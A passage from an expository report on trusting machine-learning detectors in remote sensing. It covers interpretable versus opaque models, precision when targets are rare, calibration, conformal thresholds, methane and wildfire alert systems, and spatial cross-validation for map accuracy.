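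Her next premise is that readable models are usually as accurate as unreadable ones, or nearly so. With finite data, many different models fit about equally well, and Rudin argues that a set that large probably contains a readable one. She cites a rule list that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of past offences about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. But the rule list's inputs already have meanings. A rule about the brightness of a single pixel would mean nothing to a reader, and Rudin agrees that a short list of pixels is not an explanation. Her argument also shows only that a readable model may exist, and she acknowledges that it can be hard to find.

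She adds that people who can read a model find mistakes in their data. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most, while understanding the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. The storm study only partly fits this pattern because its scientists found a suspicious spike but could not measure the benefit of removing it.

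Finally, users often have information that the model lacks, as in intelligence work, where imagery is rarely the only source. Suppose an analyst learns that a fenced compound belongs to a haulage company. If the score for "missile launcher" has a separate term for the compound, she can remove that term. If the model gives only an overall score of 0.92, she cannot tell how much to discount.

Rudin's example from environmental monitoring is less convincing than it looks. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the official air-quality index with a company's secret model, as *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also recounts. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models showed dangerous pollution and people found ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out why, but they discovered the error by comparing the output with other evidence, which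 required no access to the model. The same comparison could have been made before the fires if anyone had collected data from smoky days.

Rudin considers two rules for governments. The first would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes uses if an equally accurate readable one exists. The second, weaker rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how well readable methods do on the same task. A ministry buying a vehicle detector could adopt the weaker rule now, and it would produce the side-by-side figures that the storm study lacks.

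### The argument that tested accuracy is enough

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends the opposite priority for medicine. He notes that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Trials justified the use of such drugs, and London sees no reason to hold a diagnostic program to a higher standard.

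London also argues that good explanations can do harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because a plausible theory held that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Someone who prefers a readable model to a more accurate one accepts more missed diagnoses in return for an explanation that may be wrong.

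Expert judgement is opaque too. A radiologist or an imagery analyst can give reasons for reading an image a certain way, but may have made them up afterwards. The fair comparison is therefore between an opaque expert and an opaque classifier, and the classifier is easier to test because one can run it on thousands of cases.

London wants regulators to require more than a high score. They would restrict each system to the specific task it was validated for, and require data from varied settings, prospective trials against current practice, and continued checks after deployment. His position is closer to Rudin's than one would expect from their papers' titles. Her stricter rule forbids an opaque model only when a readable one performs equally well, and in that case London's argument about extra missed diagnoses does not apply. They disagree about how often a readable model performs equally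 well, and about how far one can trust a test.

London discusses a case that illustrates the second disagreement. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The network's developers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about what happens under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care, which is a different question.

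He is right about that, but somebody has to notice that the questions differ. A test on past records would have counted the predictions for asthma patients as correct. A trial in which doctors followed the network's advice would have exposed the problem, but only by withholding intensive care from people who needed it, whereas reading the model reveals the problem without putting anyone at risk.

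### How the arguments fare outside medicine

London's argument depends on repeatable trials and on future cases resembling the tested ones, while Rudin's depends on features that mean something. The three fields differ in how well they meet each of these conditions.

Weather comes closest to satisfying both. Scientists know from physics which measurements matter, and storms are frequent. The test scenes from a single summer covered 123 separate outbreaks, so the storm-top model can be tested well once somebody marks the tops by hand. However, the model has been given only summer daytime images of the central and eastern United States, and it does not work at night. Its texture measure was also slow. The original program would need about 30 minutes to process a full image from GOES-16, which can send a new one at least every 15 minutes. Forests and crops offer similar advantages, because mappers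 can return to the same plots year after year and know how to interpret the light that vegetation reflects at particular wavelengths.

In disaster response, a few measurable signs of damage, such as the share of a roof that is missing, would make sensible features, but they are hard to compute from a blurred picture. Tests are also few and differ from one another. The drone exercise in Florida and Missouri included only 31 damaged buildings, and the next hurricane will affect different houses, perhaps photographed with a different camera. A team with four hours to produce a map has no time to design new features, so it would need to have them ready beforehand.

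Defence intelligence is the hardest case both for readable models and for relying on testing. An engineer might list features such as a vehicle's length, turret shape and number of wheels, but a program must first find those features in an image where the whole vehicle may span a few pixels. Real examples are scarce, an analyst may never learn whether an alert was correct, and the enemy can change how its vehicles look once it suspects what the detector responds to. A military programme can seldom meet London's standard of repeated trials under realistic conditions when targets are rare. This weakens the case for trusting an opaque detector, but it doesn't mean that a readable one would work.

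How people use the output also matters. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against opaque systems compelling when the systems act autonomously, but not for every medical system that lacks an explanation. By the same reasoning, a damage map that volunteers use to choose which street to check first needs less justification than a detector whose alerts lead directly to a strike.

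### Readable sums of unreadable features

A possible compromise is to let a neural network extract the features and a readable model combine them. HASTE's faster method works this way, but its readable weights apply to unnamed features. Spielman and Zwolak point out that an EBM's explanations are only as meaningful as the features it receives.

Rudin describes a more ambitious design, the prototype network. During training, it selects patches of training images as typical parts of each class, such as the head of a blue jay. It then labels a new picture by adding up how closely its parts resemble these patches, and it can display each match. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the ordinary networks it was built from. The matches are part of the calculation rather than a post-hoc explanation, but the network also learns its own measure of resemblance. A person who sees a vehicle matched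 to a picture of a launcher may assume that the network matched the tube, when it may have matched the shadow or the gravel.

Hand-built features can also measure something other than what their names suggest. Mitchell and colleagues designed their texture measure to respond to bubbling cloud, but it responded just as strongly to the straight edge of a plume.

The compromise still has some value, because it divides one hard question into smaller ones. If a network supplies a feature called "roof missing", a tester can compare that feature with photographs of real roofs, and edit the surroundings to see whether the feature changes. When the final label is wrong, the readable sum shows which feature contributed most. But an analyst should not call the whole system readable until somebody has done those checks.

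### When reading a model adds to a test

Testing works better than inspection when the only question is how often a system is right and there are plenty of labelled cases from the conditions in which it will be used. A forester who wants to know the error rate of a national map needs a sample of field plots, because inspecting the model's curves would not reveal that rate.

Reading a model adds information when the informative cases are missing from the test or too dangerous to create. If every launcher in the archive stands inside a compound, no score on that archive can show whether a detector has learned to recognise launchers or compounds. In a readable model, a large term for "fence" would expose the problem immediately. A tester could find the same problem in an opaque detector by editing out the fences, but only if they thought to try it. A readable model's curves show every feature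 it uses, including those that nobody suspected.

Reading a model directly also helps after a failure, when developers must decide whether to collect more images, correct a term or add a new measurement. The storm researchers could make that decision from a single bad scene, whereas an error count would have shown only that the model failed on it.

Some faults cannot be found by reading a model or by testing it. If the reference data carry the wrong labels, a readable model can fit them with sensible curves, and a test against the same labels will confirm the result. Mitchell and colleagues knew that their labels marked convection because they had chosen them. A user who received only the curves, which showed scores rising for cold and bumpy cloud, could not have told whether the model had learned to find overshooting tops or storms in general.

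## From confidence score to alert when the target is rare

Moving the threshold that turns scores into alerts trades missed targets against false alarms, as with the damage maps of Jamaica. The chance that an alert is correct also depends on the share of images that contain the target (the base rate), which the user cannot adjust.

### One million tiles and a hundred targets

Suppose an analyst cuts a satellite image of a province into one million tiles, 100 of which contain a missile launcher. A detector flags 90% of the tiles with a launcher (its recall) and 1% of the 999,900 tiles without one (its false-alarm rate). It raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its 10,089 alerts are correct.

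With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate π, the general formula is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms. That requires a false-alarm rate of 90/999,900, or 0.009% (one empty tile in 11,110). Improving recall hardly helps, because even if the detector found all 100 launchers at the old false-alarm rate, only 1% of its alerts would be correct.

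Such a low rate is also hard to verify. If a tester runs a detector on n independent empty tiles and sees no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Confirming a rate of 0.009% would take about 33,000 empty tiles with no false alarms.

Adding a second check can help much more than slightly improving the first. For example, the first check might flag 90 real launchers and 10,000 false alarms. If the second passes 90% of those launchers and 1% of the false alarms, 81 launchers and 100 false alarms remain, so about 45% of the alerts are correct. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second network trained on the same images would probably mistake the same lorries for launchers.

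### One threshold, two detectors

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, compared two public detectors on 4,306 photographs. Both were trained on the same fire and smoke images. At a threshold of 0.5, the first missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the second 8.4%. To miss only 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42.

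The threshold's effect also depends on how the software combines several detections in one image. The usual rule takes the highest score. Another rule, noisy-OR, takes the three highest scores c and computes 1 − Π(1 − c), so three weak detections of 0.3 give a combined score of 0.66. At a threshold of 0.5, switching to noisy-OR cut the first detector's miss rate from 17.3% to 7.6% and raised its false-alarm rate from 0.7% to 1.1%.

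A threshold that is sensible for one purpose may be useless for another. *Constructing a Real-World Benchmark for Early Wildfire Detection* (2024) describes a project that scanned about 187,200 camera images a day and kept everything scoring above 0.2. The project was collecting training data, so false alarms were useful as examples, but a fire dispatcher would not want them.

### Calibration, and how it fails on new data

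The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from being calibrated, or right as often as its scores indicate. The software sorts the outputs into bins by score and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over all bins b,

where n_b is the number of outputs in the bin and N the total. For a search with one kind of target, conf(b) is the bin's average score for "target", and acc(b) is the share of its images that contain one. If 800 outputs average 0.95 and 90% contain the target, and 200 average 0.60 and 50% contain it, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

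When targets are rare, a detector can have a low ECE even if almost all its alerts are false. Suppose the launcher detector scores all its alerts at 0.90 and all other tiles near zero, and only 1% of the alerts are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy in the alerts is 0.89, but they make up only 1% of the tiles, so the ECE is about 0.009. A buyer should therefore ask for the calibration error of the alerts alone.

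A model that was well calibrated on old data can give misleadingly high scores on new data even if only the base rate has changed. Suppose developers calibrate a detector on an archive in which half the tiles contain a launcher. A score of 0.9 then means that launcher tiles receive this score nine times as often as empty tiles do. In a province where empty tiles outnumber launcher tiles by 9,999 to one, the same score corresponds to a probability of 9/(9 + 9,999), or 0.09%. Anyone who knows the new base rate can make this correction, but the software will keep displaying 0.9 until someone does.

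A change in the images themselves is harder to correct. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides the model's raw output z by a number T before turning it into a probability. With T = 2, an output of z = 2 gives 0.73 instead of 0.88. Developers choose the T that works best on a set of labelled images, but it may be wrong for other kinds of images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a test in which researchers chose T on clean satellite images, then added heavy cloud to them. For one group of models, the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.400 under cloud without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Averaging several models helped somewhat. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that tends to be less certain far from its training examples, roughly halved the overconfidence.

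### When the system should not answer

Abstention means the system returns no label and passes the case to a person. The simplest rule uses two thresholds. The system raises an alert if the score is above the upper one, dismisses the image if it is below the lower one, and abstains in between. This rule sends images with intermediate scores to a person, but an unfamiliar image can score 0.99 or 0.01 and bypass that review.

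Detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore needs a separate measurement. One method compares an image's features with those of the training images and abstains if the nearest training images are too far away. Mapmakers use a related measure to mark a map's area of applicability, the region that is similar enough to the training data. Another method trains several networks from different random starting points and measures how much their scores differ. If five networks give a tile scores of 0.95, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the average is 0.34, but the wide spread warns that the tile may be unfamiliar. However, networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

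Abstaining creates a lot of manual work in a large search. If the launcher detector abstains on just 1% of the tiles, a person has to examine 10,000 of them. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 1,600 hours.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to limit how often a model errs, without requiring calibrated scores. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that the method can turn almost any model's output into a set of possible labels at a confidence level the user chooses. The software can raise an alert if the set contains only "launcher" and abstain if it also contains "lorry".

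Sandireddy used a simple version to choose an alarm threshold. Take n images that contain fire or smoke, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and choose a target miss rate α. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 999 images and a target of 5%, k is 50. A new fire image is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the 50th-lowest score is at most 5%.

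With a 5% target and fewer than 19 examples, k is zero and the rule raises an alarm on every image. Avoiding this with a 1% target requires at least 99 examples. A military programme with a dozen photographs of a rare launcher therefore gets no useful guarantee from this method.

Both detectors met targets of 10%, 5% and 1% on average over 200 random divisions of the photographs into calibration and test halves. Meeting the 5% target produced false-alarm rates of 1.2 to 3.0%, and meeting the 1% target produced rates of 6.7 to 21.9%. Some fires had a score of zero because the detector found nothing, so no useful threshold would flag them.

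The guarantee assumes that calibration images and new images are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint probability. Sandireddy divides the images at random, which makes them exchangeable by design, so the results don't show how the thresholds would perform on a new camera. A new disaster or theatre of war can easily violate the assumption. For example, if snow lowers the scores of real launchers, far more than 5% of them may fall below the threshold.

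The guarantee can fail even when only the mixture of familiar cases changes. With the 5% target and the usual scoring rule, the detectors missed 8 to 9% of the images that showed only smoke, offset by a miss rate below 5% on the easier images with flames. A camera network whose images mostly show distant smoke would therefore miss more than the promised 5%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes a correction that gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. This requires suitable examples and some knowledge of the new mixture.

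*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that the standard guarantee also fails when class frequencies change. Sandireddy's threshold avoids this problem because it uses only images with fire or smoke. A drop in the number of fires does not change its miss rate, but it does lower the share of alarms that are correct.

After deployment, users can monitor whether new examples are still exchangeable with the calibration examples. The method in *WATCH* (2025) builds on ranking each new example against the calibration examples. If the new and calibration examples are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so a run of extreme ranks is evidence of a shift. But a run takes time to accumulate, and a relief team may have sent out its first maps before the shift is detected.

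### Methane plumes

Some of the most complete operational figures are for methane detection. Methane absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths. Software measures how well each pixel of a satellite image matches this absorption pattern, and a neural network searches the result for plume shapes. Roads, solar panels and dunes can produce similar patterns.

*Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United Nations Environment Programme uses a methane detection system to warn governments and companies about leaks. On small test tiles, about half of which contained a plume, averaging five networks gave a pixel-level precision of 80%. On 200 complete satellite scenes, the same ensemble found 207 of 311 plumes and raised 1,501 false alarms, so about 12% of its detections were real. Single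 networks raised 3,565 false alarms on average. Part of the difference in precision between the tiles and the scenes comes from counting plumes instead of pixels. The complete scenes also contained much more ground without plumes, including cities and mountains that were scarce in the training data.

The table shows the first 11 months of operation on three satellite instruments. Precision and recall are calculated from the counts.

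| Instrument | Confirmed plumes the model found | Plumes only analysts found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Alerts awaiting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMIT | 1,990 | 707 | 12,469 | 14% | 74% | 81,900 |
| EnMAP | 659 | 248 | 14,066 | 4% | 73% | 18,507 |
| PRISMA | 202 | 121 | 2,203 | 8% | 63% | 12,371 |
| Total | 2,851 | 1,076 | 28,738 | 9% | 73% | 112,778 |

The recall excludes plumes that both the model and the analysts missed. The precision could be overestimated, because an analyst can confirm one plume without reviewing the other alerts in the scene. Unreviewed alerts outnumber reviewed ones by more than three to one.

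A precision of 9% is tolerable here because the alerts go to analysts, who can delete a scene's remaining false alarms with one click. To confirm a plume, they check the wind, maps of oil and gas facilities, and earlier images of the same place. At least two analysts verified each plume in the dataset, and a third had to agree before anyone notified the people responsible. The programme sent 834 notifications, including one about a Libyan oil facility where wind had blown out a gas flare. The operator relit the flare on 6 June 2025.

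*Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a NASA system that adds a second check based on different evidence. After the network outlines a plume, the software divides the light from inside the outline by the light from similar ground outside it, and compares the ratio with methane's known absorption. The system alerts analysts only if the mismatch is below 0.3. People can review candidates between 0.3 and 0.5 if they have time, so the system is a working example of abstention.

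From January to March 2026, the system processed 7,976 EMIT scenes and sent 46 alerts. Analysts judged 43 correct, one incorrect and two uncertain, a precision of 93%. At the same threshold, precision was lower on images from 2024 and 2025, where analysts had confirmed 523 of 646 detections, or 81%. The system is deliberately set to miss smaller plumes in exchange for high precision, and the published alert counts do not include its recall.

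Under the older procedure, more than a month could pass before an analyst saw a scene. The automatic system usually cuts the delay between observation and discovery to about a day, although some data take a week or more to arrive from the International Space Station. EMIT recorded one very large leak on 21 February, and the system detected it on 24 February. Another satellite's image from 27 February showed no visible plume. Analysts need about 26 minutes to confirm and outline a plume, and about 10 minutes to reject a doubtful alert.

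The human labels are imperfect too. In the archive, the system found 157 real plumes that people had missed, which a test against the old catalogue would have counted as false alarms. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) reports 1,513 detections in 20,000 scenes without a known plume, and 355 of those detections were probably real. According to Růžička and colleagues at NASA, reviewers are also likely to reject an apparent plume in wilderness with no visible infrastructure, although new sites and pipeline leaks occasionally produce real plumes in such places.

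### Wildfire smoke cameras

The ALERTCalifornia network has more than 1,200 cameras on towers and mountaintops and, according to Microsoft, processes over 7 million images a day. At the false-alarm rates Sandireddy measured for a 5% miss target, that would mean 84,000 to 210,000 false alarms daily. This is probably an overestimate, because many of the fire-free test photographs showed fog, lamps and other confusing things, and successive images from one camera are nearly identical. But the volume of false alarms explains why the alerts go to dispatch centres, where people check the image before sending an engine.

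In 2024 the cameras detected 1,668 of the 7,553 wildfires (22%) in the state fire agency's jurisdiction, according to GovTech's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911*. They detected 636 of those before anyone called 911. The 22% is the recall of the whole network, and the total it is based on includes fires in canyons that no camera could see. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) calculates that only half of 817 fires from 2024 started within 10 km of a camera, though 93% started within 32 km. Jacobs (2026), in *AI Camera Network Boosts Early California Wildfire Detection*, reports about 3,600 detections in a more recent 12-month period but doesn't give the total number of fires.

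The best available precision figure for California dates from the system's first two months. In that period, the system reported 128 incidents before any 911 call, and 77 of them (60%) proved to be fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires?* (2023). The agency's later figures count the fires found but not the false alarms.

EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, describes a pilot of fire-detection cameras from Pano AI. The false-positive rate fell from about 1.6% to 0.37% during the pilot, and more than 90% of the roughly 50 alerts sent to utilities were accurate. Pano's staff check detections, which probably accounts for much of that accuracy. The final model detected 60% of test fires within four minutes of smoke becoming visible and 85% within ten.

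*Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) reports that an Arizona utility using Pano's cameras receives alerts about 45 minutes before the first 911 call on average. The utility's cameras are mostly in remote places, and the lead time would probably be shorter in a city, where residents report a fire almost at once.

General-purpose models have not solved the problem. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on frames from 17 fires. They detected 51 to 64% of the smoke, with false-positive rates of 0 to 2.4%. Given an earlier picture from the same camera for comparison, they detected 55 to 74%, but four of the models also raised more false alarms. The false-positive rates appear to be based on 84 smoke-free frames, so even a model that raised no false alarms in the test could have a true false-positive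 rate of about 3.5%.

### Forest loss and animal sounds

Forest mappers call precision "user's accuracy" and recall "producer's accuracy". *deFOREST* (2025) compares maps of tree loss made from radar, from optical satellite images and from both. Radar alone missed more of the loss. When the researchers removed optical images to imitate cloudy periods, the combined method kept about the same user's accuracy, but its producer's accuracy fell. A ranger could therefore trust an alert about as much as before, but the absence of an alert was weaker evidence that the forest was intact.

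Field checks of forest alerts often cover only flagged sites. *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection from Sentinel-1 SAR* (2026) reports that in October 2025, observers in Perekezi, Malawi, visited sites that a radar system had flagged and found active deforestation. Such visits can measure precision if the counts are published, but finding missed deforestation requires visiting places without alerts.

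*Beyond Discrimination* (2026) reports that the scores of BirdNET and Perch, two widely used models for identifying species in acoustic recordings, do not match real-world probabilities, and that users often choose thresholds arbitrarily. For the Doñana bird reserve in Spain, *A Bird Song Detector for improving bird identification through Deep Learning* (2025) raised BirdNET's threshold from the default 0.1 to 0.6 to reduce false positives, accepting that the model would miss more birds.

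*A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026), a study of an African savanna, gives a procedure for setting the threshold separately for each species. Experts listen to a sample of clips and mark the detections as right or wrong. The software then fits

P(correct | c) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₀ + β₁ logit(c))]),

where c is the score, logit(c) is ln(c/(1 − c)), and β₀ and β₁ are constants fitted to the experts' answers. Solving for a probability of 0.90 gives the threshold c*:

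logit(c*) = (logit(0.90) − β₀) / β₁.

If β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1 (invented values), the threshold is 0.77. For a species that the classifier often confuses with another, β₀ might be −1, which raises the threshold to 0.96. The procedure needs at least eight checked clips of a species, including both right and wrong detections, and these may be hard to find for the rarest animals.

### A patrol, an evacuation and a strike

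If p is a calibrated probability that the target is there, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

For a ranger patrol, a false alarm wastes fuel and a day's work, and a miss may let loggers clear more forest. If a miss is four times as bad as a wasted trip (an invented ratio), the alert threshold is 0.20. In practice, the number of rangers may matter more than the threshold. A team that can visit ten sites a week should go to the ten where a visit would do the most good, whatever their scores.

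A missed evacuation can kill people, which is a reason to set a much lower threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives 0.05, so up to 19 in 20 evacuations ordered at that score would be unnecessary. Evacuations also harm people, such as hospital patients, and people who have left home for nothing may stay put the next time. It is usually better to send someone to look when the score reaches the low threshold, and to order people out only after the fire is confirmed. Even then, someone must decide whom to evacuate and when, as the RAND researcher Patrick Roberts told Pineda and Peterson.

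A strike on a false alarm can kill civilians and is irreversible. A miss can also do harm, because the launcher may then fire. If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold is 0.99. That threshold would make the system useless to the rangers, whose patrol threshold of 0.20 would allow strikes that were far too likely to be wrong.

The strike threshold also requires the most evidence, because alerts displayed at 0.99 must be correct 99% of the time. By the 3/n rule, showing that no more than 1% of them are wrong would take about 300 independently checked alerts without an error, all from conditions like those of the next strike. That many are unlikely to be available in a new theatre of war before the first decision.

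## Designing a test that measures accuracy where the system will be used

Developers rarely have cases with verified answers from the place where people will use a system, so they usually test it on part of the data they already have. How they split that data can change the reported accuracy more than their choice of model.

The usual test is cross-validation. The software divides the labelled examples into groups called folds, trains a model on all but one fold and tests it on the one left out. It repeats this until it has tested on every fold, then combines the results. If it assigns examples to folds at random, many test examples have close neighbours in the training data.

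### How neighbours leak into the test

Suppose a field team measures 100 forest plots in each of ten valleys. If the team splits the plots at random into ten folds for cross-validation, each test plot has about 90 training plots in its own valley. A model can then score well by identifying a plot's valley and returning that valley's average. It would have no average for an eleventh valley, but the test cannot detect this because every test plot comes from a valley in the training data.

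The same thing happens when developers cut one large image into tiles, because a road or field that crosses the edge of one tile continues in the next. In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image—label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley*, Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal (2026) measured the effect on 408 adjoining tiles, each about 700 metres wide and labelled by hand with six kinds of land use. They scored five network designs by mean intersection over union, which divides the area where prediction and reference overlap by the area that either one covers, then averages the results across classes. When they tested on blocks of consecutive tiles instead of random tiles, scores fell by up to 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was more than the gap between the designs.

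Leakage may not account for the whole drop. Homes fill 31% of one test block and 74% of another, so the block test also changed the mix of land uses. On the other hand, some neighbouring tiles still ended up on opposite sides of the split, because the researchers had lost the tiles' coordinates and had to use export order as a stand-in for location. The collection also contained two mirrored copies of every scene, which the researchers kept in the same fold as the original to avoid testing the models on scenes from the training data.

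### Forest biomass in central Africa

The best-known study of this problem involves a model that predicts a quantity instead of a label, but the test has the same flaw. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, used inventories of 11.8 million trees from 113 logging concessions in five countries to estimate aboveground biomass, the mass of the trees per hectare. They averaged the plots within squares 1 km wide and removed unsuitable squares, which left 28,225 squares.

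They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were nine measurements from the MODIS satellite instrument and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil. Biomass in one square was correlated with biomass in others up to about 120 km away, so for the spatial test they grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time.

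| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model, always predicting the training average | – | 82.0 |

R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, which people commonly read as the share of variation a model explains. The model explained more than half of the variation in biomass according to the random test, but the spatial test showed that it was barely better than always predicting the average.

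In a third test, Ploton and colleagues removed all training squares within a set distance of each test square. R² fell from 0.50 with no gap to about 0.15 with a 50 km gap and almost zero beyond 100 km. They used only test squares whose conditions were within the range of the remaining training data, so a climate outside that range cannot explain the fall. Unfamiliar combinations of conditions might still have contributed.

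They also trained a random forest on only each square's coordinates, and it did about as well as the full model at every distance. The full model's satellite and environmental variables could predict a square's location to within about 25 km. The full model could therefore use those variables to work out where a square was and estimate its biomass from nearby squares.

Other teams can run the coordinates-only check with little effort. A global map of soil nematodes, which are tiny worms, had a reported R² of 0.86 from random folds. Ploton and colleagues reached 0.80 on the same data with coordinates alone, so the high score was poor evidence that the map's 73 predictors explained where the worms live.

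### When a spatial test is too hard

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that holding out whole regions can make a map look much worse than it is. They treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over every cell and compare it with each test's estimate. For each of three sampling patterns, they drew 500 training cells, trained a random forest and repeated the process 500 times.

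When the training cells were well spread, random cross-validation was nearly unbiased and both spatial methods overestimated the error. The version with a gap overestimated it severely because it removed every training cell within 350 km of the test cell, and few places on the real map were that far from a training cell. When the training cells were clustered, random cross-validation underestimated the error, while the spatial methods still overestimated it.

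Wadoux and colleagues conclude that nobody should use spatial cross-validation to measure a map's accuracy. But their results are also evidence against using the random test in central Africa, where the plots lie in dense clusters with large gaps between them. The R² of 0.14 doesn't describe the accuracy of the whole African map, because many squares have plots nearby. Ploton and colleagues came closer to a usable measure by mapping the expected R² at each location according to its distance from the nearest measured square.

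The choice of test can also affect which model a buyer prefers. In *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests*, Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026) mapped old-growth forest in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains. One of their models used features from TESSERA, a large pretrained network that summarises a year of satellite data for every 10-metre pixel. They scored the models by average precision, the measure on which the chimpanzee video scores were based. A perfect score is 1.

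In a test on separate blocks of forest, TESSERA scored 0.84, which was 0.08 more than ordinary features from the Sentinel satellites. When the researchers left a gap of 10 km between training and test data, its lead shrank to 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.11. There is therefore a reason to choose TESSERA for filling gaps between labelled parcels in the same mountains, but no clear evidence that it is better for mapping a different range. With the 10 km gap, satellite data of either kind still raised the score by 0.21 to 0.25 over terrain and distance to roads alone, so the models had learned something from it that still applied at that distance.

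Developers also use cross-validation to tune a model's settings, so the choice of test can change the map. In *Drone-based geospatial prediction modeling identifies Fasciola hepatica infection risk*, Fernandez-Camacho, Barja and colleagues (2026) predicted where a parasite infected people and sheep in a Peruvian farming community. When they switched from ordinary to spatial cross-validation, accuracy fell and the mapped risk zones moved.

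### Matching the test to the intended area

Two papers from 2026 try to resolve the dispute by giving a test the same mixture of easy and hard cases as the area to be mapped. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) call this prediction-domain adaptive evaluation in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*. They measure a location's difficulty by its distance to the nearest training point, and compare the distances between neighbouring training points with the distances from the map's cells to the training data.

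The Wasserstein distance measures the difference between the two sets of distances as the average amount the values in one set would have to shift to match the other. If every field plot lies 2 km from the next plot and every map cell lies 30 km from the nearest plot, the Wasserstein distance is 28 km. Random folds would then test the model at distances of about 2 km, which is far too easy a test for a model that has to predict 30 km away.

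K-fold nearest neighbour distance matching chooses folds so that the distances between test points and their nearest training points resemble the distances between mapped locations and their nearest training points. The folds are nearly random when the data are well spread, but whole clusters stay together when the data are clustered. Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation with four sampling patterns, and matched folds estimated the error reliably for three of them. In the fourth, the model had to predict a region without any training data, and every form of cross-validation underestimated the error. No way of dividing the data could have fixed this, because the new region had conditions that the training data did not contain.

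Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, change the weight of each test case instead of relying on the folds alone. Their target-weighted cross-validation estimates the error as

R̂ = Σ wᵢLᵢ, with Σ wᵢg(Tᵢ) = m and Σ wᵢ = 1.

Lᵢ is the error on test case i, and Tᵢ gives that case's environmental conditions and its distance from the nearest training point. The function g sorts the cases into classes, such as "more than 10 km away", and m lists the share of each class in the target area. The software searches for weights wᵢ that make each class's share of the weighted test cases match its share in the target area.

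In an invented example, a classifier mislabels 5% of 80 test cases near its training data and 30% of 20 distant ones, so its unweighted error rate is 10%. If 70% of the target area is distant from the training data, each distant case gets a weight of 0.70/20 = 0.035 and each near case gets 0.30/80 = 0.00375. The estimated error rate becomes 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 30% = 22.5%. When cases are weighted on several characteristics, such as distance and elevation, the weighted test set matches the target area's shares for each characteristic separately, but not necessarily for every combination.

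The method needs some test cases of every relevant kind. Brenning and Suesse create test cases far from the training data by removing the training points within various distances of a test point. In their main simulation, they drew 200 training points at random, in clusters, or mostly from one end of an environmental gradient. Only target weighting and a related method, which estimates the weights with a classifier, stayed nearly unbiased for all three types of sample. Matching distances alone removed the bias for the clustered sample but not for the one drawn mostly from one end of the gradient.

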